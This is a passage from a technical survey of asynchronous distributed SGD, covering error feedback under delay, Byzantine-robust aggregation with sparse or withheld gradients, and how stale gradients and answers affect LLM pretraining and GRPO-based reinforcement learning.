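In experiments with simulated delays, Candela and colleagues found that sparsification hardly affected accuracy unless it was very aggressive. Adding error feedback greatly improved convergence, but their proof does not cover that version.

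Combining two existing proofs suggests that error feedback and delays are compatible. Suppose the step size η is fixed and no gradient is longer than G. At any moment, the server has yet to apply each worker's memory and at most one further gradient from that worker. For r = 0.01, these total at most about 200ηG per worker, however long the message takes to arrive. With n workers, the server's model therefore stays within 200nηG of a virtual model that includes everything outstanding. The argument of Mishchenko and colleagues then bounds the bias by 200nLηG, which shrinks with the step size and doesn't depend on the delays. But the guarantee is weak, because with 25 workers and L = G = 1, keeping this bound under 0.1 requires a step size below 0.00002.

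If the step size η changes during training, it matters whether the worker multiplies its entries by η before storing them or when sending them. The equations above multiply before storing. After the step size falls from 0.1 to 0.001, old entries are still applied with the old step size, which is 100 times too large, as happens with the paused threads in *Game of Threads*. Candela and colleagues store the raw gradient and multiply it by the current step size when the worker sends it. This prevents the oversized steps, but the corrected model no longer takes exact SGD steps.

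### Why sparse gradients weaken robust aggregators

Suppose 25 workers each send 1% of their entries, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median to guard against 5 hostile workers, counting missing entries as zero. If the workers choose different entries, each entry is sent by only 0.25 workers on average. The median of 25 values is zero unless at least 13 of them have the same sign, so the server applies zero almost everywhere and training stops. Workers with similar data may agree on many of the largest entries, which would reduce the problem.

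Taking the median over only the workers that sent an entry is no better. Many entries would have a single sender, and a hostile worker could set any entry that nobody else sends to any value.

Krum, which picks the gradient closest to its nearest neighbours, fails in a different way. Two vectors of length a with no nonzero entries in common have a squared distance of 2a², but each is only a² from a vector of zeros. With 25 workers, 5 of them hostile, Krum scores each vector by adding up its squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours, and picks the lowest score. If the honest workers send vectors of length a with no nonzero entries in common and the hostile workers all send zeros, each hostile vector scores 14a² and each honest one 31a². Krum therefore picks a hostile vector, and it would also do so if the hostile workers sent a very short false vector instead of zeros.

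The general definition of a robust aggregator leads to the same conclusion. It allows a squared error of cδρ², where δ is the hostile share and ρ² measures how much honest workers disagree. Suppose all honest workers have the same gradient of length a, and each sends a random 1% of the entries, multiplied by 100 so that the result is right on average. Then ρ², the expected squared distance between two such messages, is 198a². With δ = 0.2 and c = 1, the permitted squared error is about 40a², whereas a server that always output zero would have a squared error of a².

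Error feedback doesn't remove this disagreement. If a worker's gradient has 100 equal entries and the worker sends one at a time, each message is ten times as long as the gradient, because it contains 100 updates' worth of a single entry. A server that clips messages to the length of a normal gradient would discard 90% of each one. If the server allows messages ten times as long, hostile workers can send them too.

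Keeping the memory on the server avoids separate memories on the workers, but it may prolong the effect of an attack. In *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020), workers send only signs, and the server takes a majority vote on each entry. In one variant, the server compresses the result of the vote and stores the compression error to use in later updates. This variant did not always perform better. One explanation in the paper is that if attackers win a vote, the error stored on the server may cause the wrong result to affect later updates.

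Byz-VR-MARINA, which Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines*, reduces the disagreement by having workers compress the change in their gradients since the previous model, which is smaller than the gradients themselves. In most rounds, each worker sends only this compressed change. The server adds each worker's change to the previous aggregate and applies a robust aggregator to the results. In the remaining rounds, chosen at random, all workers send complete gradients, which stops errors from building up.

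Smoothness limits the change in a gradient to at most L times the length of the last step. If L = 1, η = 0.001 and the last step was η times a vector of length a, the change has length at most 0.001a. Compressing this change to 1% then adds a disagreement of about 0.0002a² instead of 198a². An entry that nobody sends keeps its previous value instead of becoming zero, so the median no longer stops training. The average squared gradient falls as 1/T, apart from the error floor that different data cause in any robust method.

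The method requires compression that is right on average, such as sending random entries and scaling them up, so it doesn't cover top-k. *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to top-k. In the paper's Byz-EF21 method, the server keeps an EF21 copy h for every worker and applies the robust aggregator to these copies. The copies are complete vectors even though the messages are sparse, so the aggregator can compare them entry by entry.

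Both methods rely on synchronous rounds to keep the disagreement small. If workers report changes between different pairs of models, the differences in staleness return, and a flooding worker can make them larger.

None of these theorems covers asynchrony, top-k with error feedback and Byzantine workers together. FAR-SIGN, by Paul and colleagues, comes closest. It handles sparse messages one at a time and tolerates a minority of Byzantine workers if arrival rates are equal or known. But each worker measures the slope only for the few parameters in its message, so it can't select the largest entries of the whole gradient.

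### Messages lost after the worker has cleared its memory

All the proofs for error feedback assume that the server applies every message. A worker removes entries from its memory when it sends them, so if the message u_t gets lost, neither side has them any more. The corrected model then makes the step

x̃_(t+1) = x̃_t − η · g_t + u_t

and no later message makes up for the extra u_t.

An occasional lost message does little harm, because the worker computes its next gradient at the model the server has. If a parameter still needs to move, later gradients will reflect that. Random losses unrelated to the messages' content mostly slow training down. A worker that crashes loses its whole memory, but this is also a single loss, of at most about 199ηG when r = 0.01.

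Repeated losses are worse if they always affect the same entries. The worker with gradient (3, 1, 1) eventually sends entries 1, 2, 1 and 3 in a repeating cycle. An attacker on the network who drops every fourth message, starting with one for entry 2, removes that entry completely. The server then receives an average of (3, 0, 1) per update, a bias of length 1 at every step size. If the worker sent complete gradients, dropping every fourth message would only shorten the average by a quarter. With noisy gradients the order wouldn't be so regular, but the example shows that an attacker can remove an entry without reading the messages.

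The server can cause the same damage itself. The method of Maranjyan and colleagues discards gradients above a certain delay, and filters such as Kardam and Zeno++ reject some honest gradients. Rejecting a complete gradient wastes only that gradient, but with error feedback, the rejection also discards older entries that the worker had saved up, possibly over hundreds of updates. When a median returns zero for an entry, every worker that sent that entry loses what it had saved up for it.

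EF21 is even more sensitive, because it relies on the worker and the server having identical copies. Suppose a single worker trains on f(x) = x²/2 from x = 1, and both copies start at 0. The worker computes the gradient 1, sends the difference of 1 and sets its own copy to 1. If this message is lost, the server's copy stays at 0 and the model stays at 1. The next gradient is again 1, which equals the worker's copy, so the worker sends a difference of 0 at this and every later step, and the model never moves. With the older form of error feedback, the worker would send the next gradient, and the lost message would only delay training by one step.

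A worker can avoid losing entries by keeping them until the server confirms that it has applied them. Confirmations can get lost too, so the server has to number the messages to avoid applying one twice. An attacker who blocks a worker completely can still stop its entries from ever arriving. Meanwhile, the worker's memory keeps growing, and if the attacker later lets a message through, it may contain old gradients from thousands of updates.

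## What happens when gradients are withheld?

Bounded staleness limits only the age of the gradients that the server applies. If someone withholds every second gradient and the others arrive without delay, staleness stays at zero, but the model may still converge to the wrong solution. Whether it does depends on how the missing gradients differ from those that arrive.

### Random loss

Suppose the network loses each gradient with probability 20%, regardless of who sent it or what it contains. The gradients that arrive are still right on average, but the server applies only about 8,000 out of 10,000, which makes the part of the convergence bound that falls as 1/√T about 12% larger.

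The harm is greater if nobody resends lost messages. In the plain asynchronous protocol, a worker sends a gradient and then waits for the server to reply with a new model, so it waits forever if the gradient is lost. At a loss rate of 1%, a worker stops after 100 gradients on average, and a run with 25 workers ends after about 2,500 gradients.

When nodes exchange gradients directly, each node can wait for a set time and then take its step without the missing ones. Nadiradze and colleagues instead have each node use its own gradient in place of a missing one. For up to c lost messages among n nodes, this lowers the elastic consistency constant B from c · G/n to the order of c · σ/n. All nodes draw from the same data, so the substitute differs from the missing gradient only by noise, whereas leaving a gradient out changes the step by up to that gradient's full length.

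A worker that disappears for good also does little harm if the others have the same data. Koloskova and colleagues treat a gradient that never arrives as delayed until the end of the run. In their example with two workers, the second returns its gradient only at the last of T updates, so the maximum delay τ_max is T and the average delay τ_avg is about 2. A bound of τ_max/ε updates then guarantees nothing, because τ_max grows with the run. Their own bound of √(τ_avg · τ_max)/ε is met after about 2/ε² updates, or 20,000 for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and noise.

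### Loss that depends on the worker

If workers hold different data, it matters whose gradients go missing. A small calculation, which doesn't come from any of the papers, shows by how much. One worker has the gradient x − 1 and pulls the model towards +1, while the other has the gradient x + 1 and pulls it towards −1. With equal shares the model settles at 0. If the second worker supplies only 10% of the updates, the server applies on average

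0.9 · (x − 1) + 0.1 · (x + 1) = x − 0.8

and the model settles at 0.8. The squared true gradient there is 0.64 at every step size, even if every gradient is fresh. This violates the assumption that all workers draw from the same data. It is also the kind of error that the floor of order ζ² in Mishchenko and colleagues' theorem allows for, since ζ is 1 here.

The random assignment of Koloskova and colleagues gives both workers equally many jobs but doesn't ensure that they return the results. If the second worker returns one job in nine, it again supplies 10% of the updates. Unreturned jobs also count toward the fixed number of jobs the server keeps running, and it hands out a new one only when a gradient arrives. With 1,000 clients, ten running jobs and one client that never answers, each new job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to that client. After about 10,000 updates, that client holds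 all ten jobs and training stops.

The server can give up on a job after some time and assign a new one, but then it loses the slowest clients' data. Koloskova and colleagues expect that applying late gradients with a smaller step would cause less bias than discarding them, though this doesn't help with clients that never send a gradient.

An attacker on the network who can tell workers apart but can't read their gradients can cause this kind of loss directly. Severi and colleagues describe such an attack, which drops the messages of the workers that matter most for a chosen class.

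### Loss that depends on the gradient

Now suppose all workers share the same data, with f(x) = x²/2 and gradients x − u, where u is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The true gradient is x and the minimum is at 0. If an adversary drops every gradient with u = −1, the server receives only x − 1 and the model settles at 1, where the squared true gradient is 1. This happens however small the steps are, although every applied gradient is computed correctly and even if none is late. This is again an illustrative calculation, not a published result.

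The example violates sample-arrival independence, because whether a gradient arrives depends on the sample it was computed from. Mishchenko and colleagues' theorem for fixed step sizes doesn't need that assumption, but it doesn't cover the example either, because it requires every gradient to reach the server eventually. Their proof uses this requirement to keep the server's model close to the virtual one, and the gap between the two grows with each gradient that never arrives.

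A robust aggregator doesn't help, since there are no false gradients to limit. A server with trusted data might detect the problem, because at x = 1 the gradient it computes from that data is 1, while the gradients that arrive average 0.

Withholding is still a weaker attack than sending false gradients, because it can only change how much each honest gradient counts. Suppose the adversary withholds a share p of all gradients. The average of the rest then differs from the true gradient by p/(1 − p) times the distance between the withheld gradients' average and the true gradient. With noise of variance σ², that distance is at most σ · √((1 − p)/p), so

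bias ≤ σ · √(p/(1 − p))

In the example, where p = 1/2 and σ = 1, the bias reaches its limit of 1. An adversary who withholds 10% of the gradients can cause a bias of at most σ/3. The bias can reach that limit when the missing tenth comes from a rare class of examples whose gradients all point in the same direction. The bias from false gradients has no such limit unless the server restricts their length.

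Larger batches lower this limit because they reduce σ. Momentum should lower it too, if each worker keeps every gradient in its running average even when the message is lost. With β = 0.99, the noise in a message falls to about σ/14, so withholding half of all messages shifts the average by at most about 0.07σ. Neither remedy helps when message loss depends on the worker, because a worker's data don't average out over time.

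If a worker draws a new example after a message is lost, the adversary can keep dropping gradients until the worker sends one that suits the adversary. The worker can prevent this by resending the same gradient until the server confirms it. The adversary can then only delay that gradient or block all of the worker's messages.

### Telling silence from slowness

A silent worker may have crashed, or it may be about to send a gradient, so any deadline is a guess. If the deadline is too short, the server loses honest workers, and if it is too long, a silent worker holds up the other workers.

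Suppose up to f of n workers are hostile. The server can't safely wait for more than n − f replies, because the f hostile workers may never answer. But the f missing workers may instead be slow and honest, in which case all f hostile workers have replied. With n = 10 and f = 3, the server acts on seven replies, of which three may be hostile, so the hostile share rises from 30% to 43%. With f = 4, four of the six replies may be hostile, so the median and similar rules fail even though most workers are honest. To guarantee an honest majority among the replies, n must be greater than 3f, which lowers the tolerable share of hostile workers from one half to one third.

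This problem is worse when workers hold different data. The limit of Allouah and colleagues rules out a useful guarantee for any method at κ = 1 once a third of the workers are hostile. Three hostile workers out of ten are below that limit, but they exceed it if the server uses only seven replies and theirs are among them. If an attacker on the network delays the same three honest workers in every round, the server never uses their data.

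### How the asynchronous defences react to silence

A round of Throttle, the method that gives repeat senders less and less weight, can't end until every worker reports. Otsuka and colleagues give no timeout and no rule for removing a worker that never does. Their test with a slow worker doesn't cover this case, because that worker always reports eventually.

With 25 workers and q = 1.5, one silent worker stops training almost completely. Each of the other 24 has used up 98% of its possible weight after 11 gradients, so the model hardly moves after about 260 gradients in total. The convergence theorem is still true but useless here, because it measures progress in effective steps, which count each update by its weight, and the total stays below 49 in a round that never ends.

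An obvious repair is to end the round after n − f reports. With 5 hostile workers out of 25, the server would wait for 20 reports. Up to 5 of these could be hostile, so the hostile share could rise from 20% to 25%. The server also discards unfinished gradients at the end of each round, so the slowest honest workers might never contribute. Losing their gradients would do little harm if all workers have the same data, as the theorem assumes, and if slow gradients don't come from unusual examples. Otsuka and colleagues don't analyse this version.

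BASGD has a timeout, which *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* sets to 1 second for images and 5 seconds for language. Two hostile workers that have a buffer to themselves can hold up training for that long and make the server discard the gradients in every other buffer when it reassigns the workers. If they answer once during the next wait, they count as active again and may end up sharing a buffer again.

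Under the paper's definition, a worker is loyal only if the server also correctly receives every gradient the worker sends. An honest worker whose messages are dropped by an attacker therefore counts toward the number of hostile workers the theorem can tolerate.

Kardam's rule against flooding causes a similar weakness. With ten workers and q = 3, any seven consecutive gradients the server accepts must come from different workers. If the three hostile workers send nothing, the seven honest ones have to take turns in a fixed order, and the server is as slow as the slowest of them. If one of the seven crashes, the server never accepts another gradient.

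The table compares five methods for 25 workers, 5 of them hostile. The consequences follow from the methods' rules, not from experiments.

| Method | What the server waits for | What silence does |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | A report from all 25 workers | One silent worker stops nearly all progress |
| BASGD with 11 buffers | A gradient in every buffer | Repeated pauses; training stops once fewer than 11 workers respond |
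| Kardam with q = 5 | A worker that didn't send any of the last ten accepted gradients | Training stops once fewer than 11 workers respond |
| μ²-SGD with weights | Nothing | Training continues, but the guarantee fails once half of all updates are hostile |
| FAR-SIGN | Nothing | Training continues, but the model can move the wrong way once hostile workers outnumber the honest ones that respond |

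### When only a few workers take part

In federated learning, most workers send no gradient in any given round, even without an attack. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) note in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* that there can be millions of workers, some with a poor connection or a low battery. The server therefore requests gradients from only a small random sample.

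The hostile share of a sample can be much higher than the hostile share of all workers. If 20 of 100 workers are hostile and the server samples five at random, at least three of the five are hostile in 5.3% of rounds. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is 99.6%. One such round can ruin the model, because a hostile majority can set the median to any value. With a step size of 0.001, an aggregate of −1,000,000 moves a parameter by 1,000.

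Withholding honest workers' gradients makes a hostile majority in a sample more likely. If 40 of the 80 honest workers are offline, or someone blocks them, 20 of the remaining 60 workers are hostile. A sample of five then has a hostile majority in 20% of rounds.

Larger samples are less likely to have a hostile majority. When all 100 workers are available and 20 are hostile, a sample of 15 has a hostile majority in 0.18% of rounds, and a sample of 25 in about 0.002%. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) studies how such sampling affects robust training. According to Malinovsky and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi requires at least three times as many participants as hostile workers. At least 60 of the 100 workers would then have to participate in every round, which gives up most of the savings from sampling.

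Malinovsky and colleagues instead limit what a hostile majority can do. They build on Byz-VR-MARINA, in which the server usually adds an aggregate of the changes in the workers' gradients to its running estimate g. The new method also clips each change to the length

α · ‖x_(t+1) − x_t‖

for some factor α. Because of smoothness, clipping with α = L leaves honest changes intact if workers send them without compression. If workers compress a change to 1% of its entries and scale those up, a message can be up to 100 times as long as the change, and α has to be larger to match.

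For example, suppose L = α = 1, the step size is 0.001 and g has length 1. The last step moved the model by 0.001, so even if every sampled worker is hostile, a median of the clipped changes can alter an entry of g by at most 0.001. This limit shrinks with the step size, unlike the damage from an ordinary false gradient.

The method keeps Byz-VR-MARINA's occasional rounds of complete gradients, which here come from a larger sample of workers. If these make up 1% of rounds, about five rounds with a hostile majority fall between one and the next, which change g by about 0.5% in the example. But the server doesn't clip the complete gradients, so the larger sample needs an honest majority. With 20 hostile workers, an honest majority is certain only if the sample has at least 41 workers and all the honest ones reply.

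Malinovsky and colleagues prove convergence for losses like those of neural networks, even if the server samples only one worker in ordinary rounds and that worker may be hostile. When all workers take part, their bounds match those of Byz-VR-MARINA. They also suggest using clipping to adapt other robust methods to worker sampling, but only as a heuristic.

### Reusing an absent worker's last gradient

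The server can also keep hostile workers in the minority by using stored vectors for the absent ones. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) proposes a method called DeMoA, in which the server stores the last momentum vector it received from each worker. In every round, it aggregates the new vectors from the sampled workers with the stored vectors from the rest. Even if all five sampled workers are hostile, only 20 of the 100 vectors it aggregates are hostile.

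With samples of 5 from 100 workers, a stored vector is about 20 rounds old on average. Using these stale vectors replaces an error that no step size can reduce with one that smaller steps reduce. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada prove that DeMoA is robust when only some workers take part. In their experiments, with 20% of workers hostile and 10% participating in each round, DeMoA reached the best accuracy, while existing methods failed.

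The weighted method of Dahan and Levy and the gradient table in *Ringleader ASGD* also reuse old vectors. They all depend on absent workers coming back. Take the two workers with gradients x − 1 and x + 1 again, and suppose both compute their first gradient at x = 10. The second worker sends 11 and then falls silent. If the server keeps averaging this stored 11 with fresh gradients from the first worker, it applies

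((x − 1) + 11) / 2 = (x + 10) / 2

and the model settles at −10. Without the second worker, it would have settled at 1, which is much closer to the correct value of 0. An attacker who blocks an honest worker right after its first message can therefore do more damage when the server reuses gradients than when it ignores absent workers.

If the second worker sends a fresh gradient every 100 updates, the model converges to 0, and smaller steps can make it converge faster. After 1,000 updates, the distance from 0 has fallen from 10 to 8.9 with a step size of 0.1, and to 3.6 with a step size of 0.001. With the larger steps, the model moves almost all the way to the wrong point before each correction arrives.

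A server could discard stored gradients above a certain age. That would keep the model from settling at −10, but if the second worker never sent another gradient, the model would move to 1, the minimum for the first worker's data alone. Dahan and Levy's weights have a similar effect, because a silent worker's weight stays fixed while the others' weights keep growing.

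## How much staleness does the training of large language models tolerate?

A company that trains a large language model usually controls all its machines, so few of its gradients are false, but they can still be late. The amount of delay that is harmless depends on the phase of training. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, a delay of one update can do almost no harm. In the reinforcement learning that follows, some test runs collapsed at delays of eight updates or fewer, while others with smaller steps tolerated longer delays.

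### Where the delays arise

Pipeline training splits a large model into stages (consecutive groups of layers) and sends each batch of text through them in small portions. If the parameters must stay fixed until the whole batch has finished, GPUs idle while the pipeline fills and empties. With 16 equally fast stages and 16 portions, the forward pass takes 31 time slots, and each stage works in only 16 of them. An asynchronous pipeline fills these gaps by starting the next batch before the previous batch's update is ready.

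In PipeDream, the original design from 2019, each stage updates its own layers after every portion. The first stage waits longest for its gradients, up to 15 updates in a pipeline of 16 stages. PipeDream-2BW, from 2021, updates once per batch instead. If a batch has at least P − 1 portions for P stages, the delay is exactly one update everywhere:

x_(t+1) = x_t − u_(t−1)

where u_(t−1) is the step that the optimizer computes from the gradient at x_(t−1). This requires memory for one extra copy of the parameters.

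Local training is a second source of delay. Because connections between data centres are slow, DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each worker train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then send only the total change. In asynchronous variants, the server merges each change as it arrives, so measuring staleness in merges understates the delay. For example, if each worker trains for 500 steps between merges and three other changes arrive before its own, its change has a staleness of 3, but the server's model already includes 1,500 steps of other workers' training. As in the method of Basu and colleagues, the possible error grows with the number of local steps unless the step size shrinks to match.

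In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and the trainer makes the better answers more probable. Most answers are short, but a few are very long. *RollPacker* (2025) found that three quarters of the answers from a model with 14 billion parameters were shorter than about 755 to 1,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the task, while the longest had up to 16,000. According to *Seer* (2025), waiting for the last answers can take nearly half of the generation time. An asynchronous system keeps generating while the trainer updates the model, so the trainer uses answers from an older copy. It still computes the gradient at the current model, so only the data are out of date.

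### One update late in pretraining

Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues compared ten optimizers on models with 135 million and 360 million parameters in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel* (2026). They trained each model with and without a delay of one update, using the same settings. The table shows the larger model's final loss for six of the optimizers. The last column shows the loss after adding a correction that they call error feedback.

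| Optimizer | No delay | One update late | Late, with error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |
| Adan | 2.641 | 2.651 | 2.653 |
| SOAP | 2.581 | 2.608 | 2.590 |
| Lion | 2.624 | 2.654 | 2.642 |
| NAdam | 2.651 | 2.694 | 2.703 |
| AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The increase of 0.278 for AdamW, long the standard optimizer, means this probability typically falls by about 24%. For Muon, a newer optimizer that makes each layer's update about equally strong in all directions, the probability falls by about 1%. Repeating a run with a different random seed usually changed the loss by about 0.001.

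Of the optimizers' settings, only momentum consistently affected how much damage delay did. Higher momentum coefficients made every optimizer more tolerant of delay, perhaps because the newest gradient then counts for less in the running average. But AdamW works poorly with very high momentum even without delay. Raising its coefficient from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the smaller model's loss from 2.877 to 2.939.

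This doesn't fully explain the difference between AdamW and Muon. Zmushko and colleagues also measured how far each late update was from the one a fresh gradient would have produced, and the distance was no larger for AdamW than for Muon. The convergence theorems use this kind of distance to bound the harm from staleness, so they can't explain why the same delay hurts AdamW so much more.

Smaller batches also narrowed the gap in loss between training with and without delay, and nearly closed it for some optimizers, but very small batches made training worse even without delay. With batch size and step size both tuned, AdamW's best loss with delay on the smaller model was still more than 0.06 above its best loss without delay, compared with about 0.01 for Muon.

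### Correcting a delay of one update

One possible remedy is to estimate how the gradient has changed since the worker computed it. A Taylor expansion gives

g(x_t) ≈ g(x_(t−1)) + curvature · (x_t − x_(t−1))

Computing the curvature takes too many resources for a large model, so DC-ASGD, a method from 2017, replaces it with λ times the square of each gradient entry, where λ is a tuning constant. In tests by Zmushko and colleagues, gradient entries were around 10^(−5) and parameter changes around 10^(−3), so the correction was about λ · 10^(−13). At λ = 10^6, this was only 1% of the gradient, and the loss stayed the same to three decimal places. At λ = 10^8, the correction was as large as the gradient and made training worse. The squared gradient seems to have been a poor substitute for the curvature.

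Training without delay at the start reduced AdamW's gap from 0.278 to 0.046, but the loss jumped when the delay began. Removing the delay near the end hardly helped.

Error feedback worked better for most optimizers. When the gradient from x_(t−1) arrives, the trainer knows which update it should have made one step earlier. It takes back the update it made then, puts the right one in its place, and uses the right one again for the current step:

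x_(t+1) = x_t − 2u_(t−1) + u_(t−2)

This is a linear forecast, so if the last two updates were 1.0 and 0.9, the trainer applies 0.8. The correction closed more than half the gap for Muon and about 90% for AdamW, but it made results slightly worse for Adan and NAdam. When Zmushko and colleagues applied the same formula to the raw gradients instead of the finished updates, training diverged.

Zmushko and colleagues then trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using Muon. The final loss was 1.906 without delay, 1.911 with a delay of one update, and 1.906 with error feedback. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was 59.2%, 59.0% and 58.8%, so error feedback lowered the loss but didn't raise accuracy. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap didn't grow between 50 and 200 billion tokens. They leave open whether this holds for trillions of tokens.

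Longer delays did more harm. Under the original PipeDream schedule, the 135-million-parameter model matched synchronous training with 4 stages, but with 16 stages even the best configuration was more than 0.03 worse. The paper attributes this to the variation in delay between stages. But under that schedule most stages also have delays longer than one update, and each update uses a smaller batch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variation.

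### Learning from an older model's answers

Most of the experiments on stale answers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward for the same prompt from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

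To account for stale data, GRPO weights each token by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Multiplying the ratios of all tokens in an answer would correct exactly for the answer having come from an older model, but the product can become enormous. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and this one answer would dominate the batch. Systems therefore usually clip each token's ratio separately. With the common limit of 0.2, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once the current model makes it more than 1.2 times as probable as the old one did. Clipping prevents extreme updates but introduces a bias, and in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), delay enters the convergence bound through this bias.

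In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested training on stale answers without further correction. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems, always using answers from a copy of the model that was 8, 16 or 32 updates old. Training collapsed after about 220, 150 and 130 updates respectively and did not recover, while synchronous training remained stable.

Xu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each gradient and the previous one. In synchronous training it stayed near zero, with 91% of values between −0.05 and 0.05. At a staleness of 16, it began to rise around update 80, before the collapse at update 150. They conclude that stale gradients keep pushing the model in the same direction until it overshoots.

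Their remedy, Gradient Alignment Control (GAC), leaves the gradient unchanged if the cosine's absolute value is at most 0.05 and skips the update if it is 0.3 or more. In between, it shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous gradient. At a cosine of 0.2, for example, it reduces that part to a quarter. The table gives the average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks at a staleness of 16. "Best alternative" is the better of two earlier corrections, M2PO and BAPO.

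| Model | Synchronous | Stale, plain GRPO | Stale, best alternative | Stale, GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24.9% | 21.4% | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 38.9% | 32.9% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 54.4% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% | 53.7% |

The convergence analysis of Xu and colleagues splits the applied gradient in the familiar way into the true gradient, a bias b_t from staleness, and noise. For an objective J that training tries to raise, the smallest expected ‖∇J(x_t)‖² during the run is at most

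2Δ/(ηT) + 2Lησ² + 4Lη · (average of E‖b_t‖²) − 2 · (average of E⟨∇J(x_t), b_t⟩)

The third term grows with the size of the bias. The last term lowers the bound when the bias points the same way as the true gradient. Xu and colleagues assume that the bias reinforces the previous gradient and that the previous gradient's direction still agrees with that of the true gradient. Under these assumptions, alignment between gradients improves the bound. They explain the collapse by arguing that repeated reinforcement makes the bias grow, which the theorem doesn't prove. They also show that removing the part of the bias along the previous gradient makes the bias smaller, but their calculation ignores that GAC also removes part of the true gradient.

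### Delay times step size

According to the theory of late gradients, the harm should depend on the delay multiplied by the step size. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. The copy of the model that writes the answers receives the current parameters every S updates, so its lag grows from 0 to S − 1 updates and then returns to 0. The table shows how many updates it took for training to collapse. The results were the same for both models.

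| S | η = 10^(−6) | η = 5 · 10^(−7) | η = 2 · 10^(−7) | η = 10^(−7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run with S · η up to 1.6 · 10^(−6) was stable, and every run at 3.2 · 10^(−6) or above collapsed. Doubling the delay therefore requires roughly halving the step size, as the theory suggests. Song and colleagues also derive a bound on the bias proportional to the lag times η, provided the model stays in a region where the gradient changes smoothly.

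Their second finding is less certain. Among the runs that collapsed, the time until collapse depended only on the step size, not on S. But they date a collapse by the first new copy of the model that shows it, so at S = 32 the times are accurate only to within 32 updates. Xu and colleagues, who used another model and kept the lag constant, found that training collapsed sooner with longer lags at the same step size.

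The results also show that a low cosine doesn't guarantee that a run will stay stable. At S = 32 and η = 10^(−7), the cosine fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only shortly before the reward dropped. A method like GAC, which acts when the cosine rises, might then have little time to react, although Song and colleagues didn't test this.

### Limits and corrections in current systems

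A small delay already brings most of the speed. *Part II* (2025), which describes the ROLL Flash system, shows that K generating workers need on average at most

μ/K + M/Q

seconds per answer, where μ is the average time for one answer, M the longest time, and Q the number of answers they can generate before having to wait. Suppose that 64 workers need 20 seconds on average and 400 seconds at most, and that a batch has 512 answers. If they wait after every batch, the bound is 1.09 seconds per answer. If they wait after every second batch, it falls to 0.70, and after every ninth to 0.40. Even with no waiting at all, it would be 0.31. ROLL Flash lets the operator set how many updates the generating copy may lag behind.

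Other systems have similar limits. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), AReaL limits how far generation can run ahead of training and uses older answers first. DORA allows a fixed range of model versions and moves on only after it has collected every answer from the oldest. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cap on the share of training data from earlier versions of the model.

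Li and colleagues tested maximum lags of up to 8 updates on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that higher limits slowed early learning, most clearly at 8. They split an answer's lag into the part that builds up during writing and the part that builds up while the answer waits for the trainer. For example, if the generating system writes the first half of an answer with version 10 of the model and the second half with version 12, and the trainer uses it at version 15, the average lag is 4 updates, of which 1 comes from writing and 3 from waiting.

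PACE filters out answers only when too many are waiting. It counts the waiting lag in full but discounts the writing lag if the model's probabilities for the written text have hardly changed. On six maths benchmarks, PACE reached 41.3% accuracy, compared with 41.1% for synchronous training and 36.3% for asynchronous training without the filter. When the model could also run code, PACE reached 47.9%, synchronous training 45.1% and asynchronous training without the filter 29.2%. In a timing test, an update took 28 seconds with PACE, 26 without the filter and 97 in synchronous training.

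Other corrections keep the old answers but reduce their influence. M2PO leaves out the tokens with the most extreme importance ratios, and VCPO adjusts the step size according to the number of answers that effectively contribute to an update. *Stale but Stable* (2026) tightens the clipping limit for the stalest tokens. *Seer* reported in 2025 that many practitioners still preferred synchronous training because it converges best and keeps rewards stable.

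### Do long answers count for less?

Long answers take longer to generate, so an answer's arrival time depends on the data. This violates sample-arrival independence, which many of the convergence theorems assume. The amount of harm depends on how the system handles late answers.

Suppose half of all answers take one minute and half take ten, and each worker starts a new random prompt as soon as it finishes the last. In the first ten minutes, only short answers arrive. After several hours, about half of all finished answers are long, because each worker eventually completes everything it starts. If the trainer uses every answer at full weight, the bias toward short answers is temporary.

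*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes this effect. Short answers finished first and dominated the early batches, so the system can discard some of them until the mix of lengths settles. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) found little imbalance across tasks in two asynchronous runs on machine-learning engineering, where the number of training steps per task stayed within two of the median. This measure doesn't account for answer length, so a system could use every task equally often and still favour the shorter attempts at each.

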